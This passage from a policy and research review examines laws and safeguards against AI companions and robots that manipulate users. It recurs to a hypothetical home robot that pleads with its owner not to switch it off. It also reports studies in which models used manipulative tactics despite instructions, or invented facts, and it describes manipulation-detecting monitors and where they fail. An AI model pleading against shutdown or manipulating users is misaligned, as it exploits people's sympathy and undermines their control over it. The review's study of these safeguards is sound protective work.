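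China's Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services came into force on 15 July 2026. Five government agencies issued them, including the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). The regulator had published a draft in December 2025 and adopted the measures in April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence authority governance in Interim Measures*. Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) lists users' emotional dependence among the risks that were growing before the measures.

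Duball explains in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* that the measures limit how models may behave and make providers liable for violations. Providers must assess a service's safety and report to the provincial internet regulator before launching it. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, they must do so again when the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. Neither California's law nor New York's requires a safety assessment before launch.

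The draft shows most clearly how the regulator thought about manipulation. According to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*, it covered services for the public in mainland China, but not companies' internal tools or products for users abroad. It would have banned providers from using algorithmic manipulation, misleading information or "emotional traps" to lead users into unreasonable decisions. Providers of emotional companionship would also have had to offer an easy way to leave and would have been barred from obstructing users who wanted to go. The home robot's plea closely fits both descriptions, regardless of its owner's age or whether she pays. Regulators often revise drafts before adopting them, so these clauses are better evidence of the regulator's aims than of what a court would enforce.

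The Chinese approach regulates a service because it is humanlike and interacts emotionally with users. A humanlike manner seems to increase attachment more reliably than it increases compliance, so this approach is easier to defend as protection against dependence than as protection against manipulation in general.

### Which rules reach robots and toys

Most of these laws can apply to a robot, even though lawmakers wrote them mainly with apps in mind. The table applies the laws, as they stood in early December 2026, to the pleading robot.

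| Rule | Status | Does it reach a robot or toy? | Adult owner | Child owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | In force | Yes | Banned if significant harm is likely | Same condition, but less harm may be enough |
| EU unfair practices directive | In force | Yes, if used for selling | Possibly misleading or aggressive | Stronger case, since sellers may not directly urge children to buy |
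| EU Digital Fairness Act | Proposed | Only if the robot counts as an online interface | Banned if likely to manipulate | Banned if likely to manipulate |
| EU KIDS Act | Proposed | Only if its software counts as a companion or general chatbot | Not covered | Banned if likely to create dependency |
| US FTC Act | In force | Yes | Possibly deceptive or unfair | Possibly deceptive or unfair |
| California SB 243 | In force | Yes, except simple smart speakers | Allowed | Allowed, with reminders |
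| New York S. 9051-B | From January 2027 | Yes, if it converses | Allowed after an age check | Banned |
| China's measures | In force | Probably, if it imitates a person | The draft barred obstructing users who want to leave | The same |

Article 5 is the provision that applies most clearly to robots. The European Commission gives the examples of an AI toy that rewards children for climbing furniture and handling sharp objects, and a care robot that forces an older person into activities against their will. Its ban also covers sounds and physical sensations, so a robot could break it without speaking.

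The American laws regulate conversation. New York's covers any generative AI with a "natural language interface", including one that uses sound, and has no exemption for devices, so it would normally cover a talking teddy bear that runs on a language model. California exempts a stand-alone smart speaker only if it neither sustains a relationship nor tends to produce an emotional response. The home robot does both, so it would not qualify for this exemption.

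A robot dog that cannot talk would fall outside both laws because it uses no language. It could whimper when a child reached for its switch, hang its head and follow the child to the door, which might work as well as a spoken plea, or better. The EU's new toy safety regulation is broader and requires manufacturers to consider the risks that digital toys pose to children's mental health, but it will not apply until 2030.

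### Free speech, vagueness and age checks

Technology and business groups strongly opposed New York's second law, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. Alex Bores, who sponsored it in the state Assembly, replied that lawmakers had to regulate chatbots to prevent more teenage deaths. His reply is a good answer to anyone who thinks the problem is too small to regulate, but it does not show whether these particular rules are sound.

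The free speech objection is mainly American, because US courts seldom let the government restrict speech based on its content. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors for this reason. New York's ban on chatbots giving minors personal opinions may face the same challenge. A chatbot that told a pupil which character in a novel it found most interesting would appear to violate that ban.

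Supporters can reply that a chatbot's manner is a product feature and that no human is expressing a view. In May 2025, the federal judge in Megan Garcia's lawsuit against Character.AI declined, at that early stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The parties settled before a higher court could decide the question. The supporters' reply is strongest for the home robot's sales pitch, because the US Constitution does not protect misleading commercial claims, and weaker for opinions about novels.

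Vagueness is a problem for any rule about relationships. Roeingh points out that the KIDS Act would leave providers to work out when attachment becomes dependency, and that a chatbot can seem like a friend without ever calling itself one. Dependency may be impossible to judge from a short test, since attachment can take weeks to grow. New York's list is more concrete, but a company could still reasonably wonder whether telling a child "good question" counts as flattery.

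Broad definitions can also cover products that nobody meant to regulate. In *Leveling Up Regulation*, Frei, Kartheuser and Sparzynski argue that a proposed federal law, the CHAT Act, could treat AI characters in video games as companions. On the day he signed SB 243, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill because he feared it might amount to a complete ban on minors' use of companion chatbots.

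Regulators can reduce the uncertainty by publishing examples, as the Commission did for Article 5, or by adding specific designs to a blacklist. New York's attorney general can also issue detailed rules, but can use the same power to identify more forbidden features. Companies may therefore understand the current prohibitions better but be less sure which features will be forbidden later.

Age checks also raise a privacy concern, because people tell companion chatbots things they would not want linked to their name. New York's law requires operators to offer more than one way to verify age, and at least one must either work without government identification or keep the user anonymous to the operator. Operators must delete the information immediately after the check unless another law requires them to keep it. They cannot accept a user's claim to be an adult without checking it, but they can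 accept a claim to be a minor. These safeguards address much of the privacy concern if companies follow them.

Age checks work less well for a shared device. An app usually belongs to one person, but a home robot talks to whoever is in the room. If a mother passes the age check, the robot may legally plead with her not to switch it off, but her son may be the one who tries to. The operator breaks New York's law only if it knows the user is a minor or has not properly checked the user's age, and it is unclear whether the mother's check would count for her son. To be safe, the maker could give everyone the restricted version or have the robot identify each speaker by voice or face, which would mean collecting more data about the family.

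## Safeguards in models, products and robots

If a law forbids a robot to plead with its owner, the maker has to find a way to prevent it. The maker could retrain the language model, limit the robot's access to information about its owner, add warnings to the conversation, or change how the robot looks and how it talks about itself. Researchers have tested warnings much more thoroughly than the other options, and almost always in text.

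### Rules and training for the model

Developers publish rules for how their models should behave and train the models to follow them. One example is OpenAI's Model Spec, which the company named as a replacement for the persuasion category it dropped in 2025. Even before anyone measures its effect, a published rule against manipulation lets outsiders compare what a model does with what its developer promised.

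A model's rule against manipulation has to hold even when a business gives it something to sell. In the Google DeepMind experiments, a model told not to deceive anyone still used some manipulative tactics when it had a side to argue for, but seldom did when it only had to help a simulated user decide. Developers might therefore prevent more manipulation by limiting the goals businesses can give a model than by listing forbidden tactics. These results come from instructions in a prompt, though, and training may change behaviour more reliably.

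Developers can also train a model to seek less of a relationship with its users. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, people were less sad to part from the more distant models but found them less engaging at first, which gives companies a reason not to choose such models. It is unknown whether a distant manner makes people harder to persuade.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a technical report on the risks of advanced models, describes a training method that makes a model harder to persuade. When other models tried to persuade the Chinese model Qwen, the method reduced shifts in Qwen's opinions by 62 per cent in a small version and by 49 per cent in a larger one. The test involved no people, and the method does not make a model any less manipulative towards its users.

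The researchers started with 9,566 records of human behaviour, and GPT-4o added reasoning about how people with different personalities resist persuasion. They trained Qwen to imitate this reasoning, then rewarded it for keeping its position while another model argued with it. The smaller model's individual results average closer to 60 per cent than 62, but the effect appeared against all eight persuaders, and the researchers report no loss of general ability.

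This training could still protect people indirectly. Suppose a customer's AI assistant negotiates with a shop's sales agent over a warranty. The assistant would represent the customer poorly if it gave way to any confident argument. But training it to keep its position may also make it ignore good arguments, and a measure that counts every change of opinion as a failure cannot detect this problem.

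### Limiting what an agent knows

A company can also control the information a model receives without changing the model itself. *Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans* (Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel, 2026) proposes a theory of how this would work, called the knowledge-based persuasion model. It covers the information an agent has about itself (its role and personality), the user, and the subject and setting. This knowledge shapes what the agent says, which shapes how the user responds. Designers cannot script every reply of a language model, so they would guide its behaviour by choosing the information it has.

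*Knowledge is power?*, by Vonschallen, Thür and colleagues, tested part of the theory with 113 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland. Participants divided hours among fitness programmes, and made similar choices about nutrition plans and investments. They then chatted with Charlie, an on-screen agent that looked like a Pepper robot and argued for whichever option they had given least. The researchers measured how much participants then increased that option, as a percentage of the largest increase possible. Someone who raised cardio training from one hour out of six to five would score 80 per cent, having added four of the five hours they could have added.

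| What Charlie had | Average share of the possible increase |
|---|---|
| Basic instructions only | 6.4% |
| An assertive, outgoing personality | 10.3% |
| Information about the user and earlier conversations | 11.0% |
| Details of the options | 9.3% |

Each of these groups had 20 to 26 people. Across the whole experiment, information about the user and details of the options each had a statistically significant overall effect on persuasion, but the effect of the option details fell just short of significance when the researchers left out one questionnaire. The test of personality was inconclusive. The researchers calculated that the experiment had a good chance of missing real effects, so it is weak evidence about how much any of these limits would protect users.

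The transcripts show how limiting an agent's knowledge can fail. When Charlie had no details of the options, it sometimes invented them, recommending smoothies that were not on the menu and quoting growth forecasts for fictional companies. Such a limit could make an agent slightly less persuasive by making it less truthful, which would be worse for the user overall.

Charlie also learned about people during the conversation. In the conversations that Vonschallen and colleagues analysed in detail, 48 per cent of Charlie's messages contained personalised arguments when it had information about the user, compared with 18 per cent when it had none. One participant asked it to consider their age, and it did. Limiting stored data cannot prevent this without making the agent useless as an adviser.

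Limits on stored data therefore seem most useful where timing and memory matter. Personalisation added very little to persuasion in the political experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, so hiding a user's age or party from a chatbot would change little. A home robot that cannot record when its owner is tired or upset cannot time its sales pitches for those moments, but it also cannot remember a worry its owner would want it to remember.

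### Telling people that they are talking to AI

The simplest warning is a label that identifies the speaker as AI. The EU has required this of chatbots since August 2026, unless it is already obvious that they are AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested whether such a label makes a chatbot less persuasive. In the last week of July, 1,500 UK adults talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies on behalf of a campaign. Everyone used the same chatbot, but the on-screen notice varied.

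Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without a notice and by 13.1 points with a prominent AI label. The experiment was large enough to rule out any effect of the label greater than 3.7 points. Of the participants shown the label, 98 per cent remembered it.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest that participants learned nothing new from the label. Between 98 and 99 per cent knew they had talked to AI, even in the group without a label. But labels also made no difference in an experiment where many people could not tell who had written the text. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a policy message written by GPT-4o. Among those who saw no label, 39 per cent thought a human had written it and 31 per cent thought AI had. Messages with an AI label changed opinions almost exactly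 as much as unlabelled ones, with a difference of 0.11 points. People may have judged the arguments by their content, whoever they thought had written them.

Older results were more mixed. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes one experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as coming from AI, and another in which people disliked vaccine messages with an AI label. But people can think less of a message and still change their minds as much, which may explain part of the disagreement.

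Sartore and Signori found this kind of split in responses to health advice. In *Splitting Source Evaluation and Compliance*, they showed 338 women aged 40 to 80 a message recommending either breast screening or psychotherapy. The message came from either a human professional or a realistic avatar of the same person, clearly identified as AI. The women trusted the avatar less (5.08 against 5.73 on a seven-point scale) and thought its message less accurate, but their intention to follow the advice was almost the same (4.82 for the avatar and 4.72 for the human). Sartore and Signori also report that the avatar seemed eerier, although the averages in their table show the opposite.

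They conclude that health services can be open about using avatars without losing the public's cooperation. This is plausible, but the experiment had no group that saw the avatar without being told it was artificial, so it cannot show what effect the disclosure had. The women also only stated their intentions and did not book appointments. If the result holds for behaviour, it is also worrying, because a dishonest clinic could disclose its use of an avatar and still keep people's cooperation.

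An AI label could matter much more to someone who believes a chatbot is a person, like the man who died on his way to meet "Big sis Billie", but none of these experiments tested people who believed this about a companion. A label might fail if the chatbot contradicts it.

### Telling people what the AI is trying to do

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed a third group the AI label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for, the method it would use and an order to conceal its goal. Support for the policy rose by 6.3 points, half as much as among people who saw no notice. People in this group rated the conversation as more manipulative and argued against it more in their minds, but they were not significantly angrier. They chatted for as long as the others, so the smaller effect was not due to people leaving early.

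A much vaguer warning may work about as well. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested warnings that developers and users can prompt language models to persuade or manipulate, and that such models may present only one side of an issue. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warnings reduced changes in political opinion by 48 per cent. Telling people which side the AI would take made no detectable difference. The warnings did not significantly reduce general trust in AI.

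Unlike disclosure of a chatbot's instructions, a general warning does not depend on the honesty of the company behind the chatbot. A school or a newspaper could give it. An unscrupulous campaign could publish harmless instructions and use different ones, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

Either kind of notice may become less effective as people see it repeatedly. Both may also weaken honest persuasion. A chatbot that helps smokers quit would have to announce that it is trying to change their behaviour, and some smokers might then resist good advice. Orchinik and Rand call for research on this. Disclosure is the fairer of the two notices to an honest service, because users can see that they share its aim.

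Shopping choices may be harder to protect from AI persuasion than political opinions. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) describes experiments in which 2,012 people shopped using search results or a chatbot. One group received an explicit warning that the chatbot would promote some products, and saw "Sponsored" beside those products throughout. The researchers concluded that such measures do not appear to be enough to make the chatbot's persuasion clear to shoppers. People see sponsored products on most shopping sites and may have learned to ignore the label. A shopping assistant also influences which products a customer considers, so a customer who distrusts its praise may still choose from its list.

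In politics, disclosure may address most of the present risk. Velez and colleagues conclude from their eight-week field experiment that a company would have to persuade people openly to have much effect, and that open persuasion is easier to regulate. This reasoning does not extend to the warranty robot. Its maker could post a sign explaining why it chose the robot's face, but researchers have tested such disclosures of intent on arguments rather than faces, and a face might still influence people who know its purpose.

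### Pointing out tactics during the conversation

Some tools try to identify manipulation as it happens. The notices that Smith and colleagues tested were part of one such tool, an interface called DISARM. After the chatbot's third reply, DISARM displayed a warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, it tagged each manipulative reply with the type of pressure, and users could click to see the exact phrase, the tactic and the hidden incentive behind it. DISARM cut the average shift toward the chatbot's objective from 15.3 points out of 100 to 3.3.

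DISARM could not yet work on a commercial chatbot. The researchers had the chatbot choose a tactic before writing each reply, and DISARM read this plan, which a company that wanted to manipulate people would not supply. When Smith and colleagues had a language model look for tactics in the text alone, its agreement with human readers was barely better than chance (0.01 to 0.11). The two human readers agreed only moderately with each other (0.35 to 0.49), so part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as a tactic.

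*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool in which an animated dog sits beside the conversation and reacts when a separate model detects one of five dark patterns in the text, such as flattery or favouritism towards a brand. The researchers tested it on 150 people who planned a trip and prepared a work presentation with an AI assistant scripted to use such patterns. People followed the assistant's slanted recommendations 71.7 per cent of the time without the tool, and 53.7 per cent of the time when it gave brief alerts at the moment of detection.

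The other three versions of the tool had no significant effect. Two of them taught people about dark patterns beforehand, and the third required a written response to each alert. With about 30 people per group, the experiment may have been too small to detect a benefit from these versions. The version requiring a written response also did not do significantly worse than the one with brief alerts.

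The alerts worked without making participants better at spotting manipulation. Participants could flag suspicious replies, but 80 per cent never flagged one that contained a dark pattern. Flattery was the hardest to notice. Participants flagged it 4 per cent of the time and followed the advice that came with it 77 per cent of the time. A tool that relies on user reports to detect manipulation would therefore miss most of it.

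People who recognise manipulation may also not know how to respond to it. In the conversations with DISARM, about 40 per cent of users' messages contained no resistance, and fewer than 5 per cent challenged the chatbot's motives. Users' intention to act on the advice also fell less than their opinion of the chatbot. Smith and colleagues worry that a warning tool could reassure people that it is safe to keep talking. They suggest the tool should also offer an alternative, such as a new conversation or a source other than AI. They also argue that the chatbot should change its approach when a user objects, for example by presenting the other side.

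A home robot would be harder to monitor than a chatbot. It may have no screen on which to highlight a phrase, and interrupting speech mid-sentence is more disruptive than placing a tag under a message. The robot's gestures would also be missing from a transcript.

### Limits on how human a machine may seem

Designers could instead remove the humanlike features that manipulation might exploit. In *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, Babel, Saunderson and Rismani (2026) sort machines by what they are presented as. They regard humanlike design as deception when it suggests qualities the machine does not have, and propose that designers justify each step toward humanlikeness beyond what a product needs.

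| Level | How the machine presents itself | Example | Where it might be acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | As a machine, with no humanlike features | A robot vacuum that does not speak | Cleaning, delivery, search and rescue |
| 1 | As humanlike but openly a machine | "I am just a robot" | Most products |
| 2 | As having aims of its own | "I believe in you! Keep going!" | Coaching, education and possibly therapy |
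| 3 | As having feelings and a lasting self | "I will miss you if you die" | Rare emergencies |

The level depends on what a machine claims as well as on its shape. A robot vacuum that says it loves vacuuming is at level 3, but it returns to level 1 if it adds that it is joking and cannot love anything. The home robot that says it is afraid of the dark is also at level 3, and no emergency justifies its claim. The framework also covers movements that express emotion, so it would apply to a robot dog that whimpers at its off switch, even if the dog has no language.

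Babel and colleagues have not tested the framework, but there is some evidence that claims of feeling influence people. They cite an experiment in which a small robot tried to change people's estimates of the number of jelly beans in a jar. It was more persuasive when it said that agreement would make it happy than when it cited its computer vision system. A chatbot's claim to need the user also slightly delayed people's departure in the experiment on goodbyes by De Freitas and colleagues.

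Reminding people that the speaker is only a robot may protect them much less than removing its claim of fear. AI labels did not make chatbots less persuasive, and a spoken reminder gives people the same information. A maker who wants to stop a robot from exploiting sympathy should therefore remove the claim rather than correct it afterwards.

The exceptions are the weakest part of the framework. A robot that tells a cancer patient it will be upset if they skip their medicine is using guilt, even if the medicine would save their life. Babel and colleagues would allow this only with consent, which they want designers to obtain through a real conversation about aims, methods and risks. But a person with dementia may forget having agreed, and a company could describe almost any companion as therapeutic. The framework also assumes designers mean well, as Babel and colleagues acknowledge. The warranty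 robot could meet the standard for level 1 by saying it is a robot, even if its face still made customers less careful.

### Banning robots that pass for people

A stricter proposal is to ban robots that people cannot distinguish from humans, so that anyone who meets a robot knows at once what it is, without having to ask or look for a mark. Supporters fear that criminals could use such robots to impersonate people's relatives, much as they already copy voices. A company could also make many identical robots, and people who had come to trust one might trust another with a different owner and purpose. People might also start to suspect one another of being robots.

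The evidence on compliance gives this proposal little support. Human likeness made little clear difference in the small experiments with the Nao robot and the android, though neither tested a robot that people mistook for a human. In text conversations, believing that a chatbot is human may not matter much either. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite research in which chatbots changed people's minds about as much when people took them for AI as when they took them for humans.

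Impersonation is a better reason to ban humanlike robots. Someone who gives money to a robot they mistake for their daughter has been deceived about who is asking, rather than persuaded by an argument or a pleasant face. That deception would be harmful even if humanlike robots had little effect on people on average. But the robot would have to pass for a particular person. Robots that can do that are the hardest to build, and for now a criminal can copy a voice far more cheaply.

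The main objection to a ban comes from care and therapy, where a humanlike robot might comfort a lonely patient, keep a child's attention or stand in for someone who has died. Babel and colleagues think that a therapeutic companion may work only if it seems to have aims of its own. But a robot can encourage a patient, make eye contact and hold a conversation while plainly looking like a machine. Paro, a robot used in dementia care, looks like a baby seal. Searches in late 2026 found no trial that compared a robot indistinguishable from a human with an obviously artificial one in care or therapy, so any benefit lost through a ban is unproven.

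A ban would also need to specify who must be able to tell a robot from a human. A robot that is obviously artificial to a nurse may seem human to a patient with dementia or poor eyesight, and such patients are among the people most likely to live with a care robot. A regulator could require a feature that nearly everyone would notice, such as an unnatural skin colour. Theatres and film-makers could be exempt, because their audiences expect illusions.

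A narrow ban therefore seems a reasonable protection against impersonation, mainly because it would have so few downsides. Some supporters would go further and heavily regulate any robot with a humanlike face, voice and gestures. Like treating every humanlike product as high-risk, this would burden harmless machines and miss manipulative ones that look plain.

A robot of any appearance can also stand beside a customer or bring up the same subject every evening. Its maker could program it to keep its distance, never start a sales conversation, and drop a subject once someone has refused. An inspector could check these rules on the finished robot without judging intent. None of the experiments on physical presence tested such rules.

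The table matches each source of susceptibility with the safeguard that acts on it most directly.

| Source of susceptibility | Safeguard | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Not knowing what the AI is trying to do | Disclosure of its aims, or a general warning | Strong for political opinions, where both roughly halved the effect; discouraging for shopping |
| Not noticing manipulative tactics | Alerts during the conversation | Moderate; the larger effect depended on access to the chatbot's own plan |
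| The agent's knowledge of the user | Limits on stored data and memory | Weak; one small experiment |
| Humanlike manner | No claims to have feelings | Weak and indirect |
| Attractive or trustworthy-looking face | Disclosure of why the maker chose it | Untested |
| Physical presence | Rules on distance and on starting sales conversations | Untested |
| Emotional attachment | A model that seeks less of a relationship | Moderate for attachment; unknown for compliance |
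| Mistaking a machine for a person | AI labels, or a ban on robots that pass for people | Untested on people who are actually mistaken |
| An AI assistant that other models can easily persuade | Training to keep its position | Moderate, but only in tests between models |
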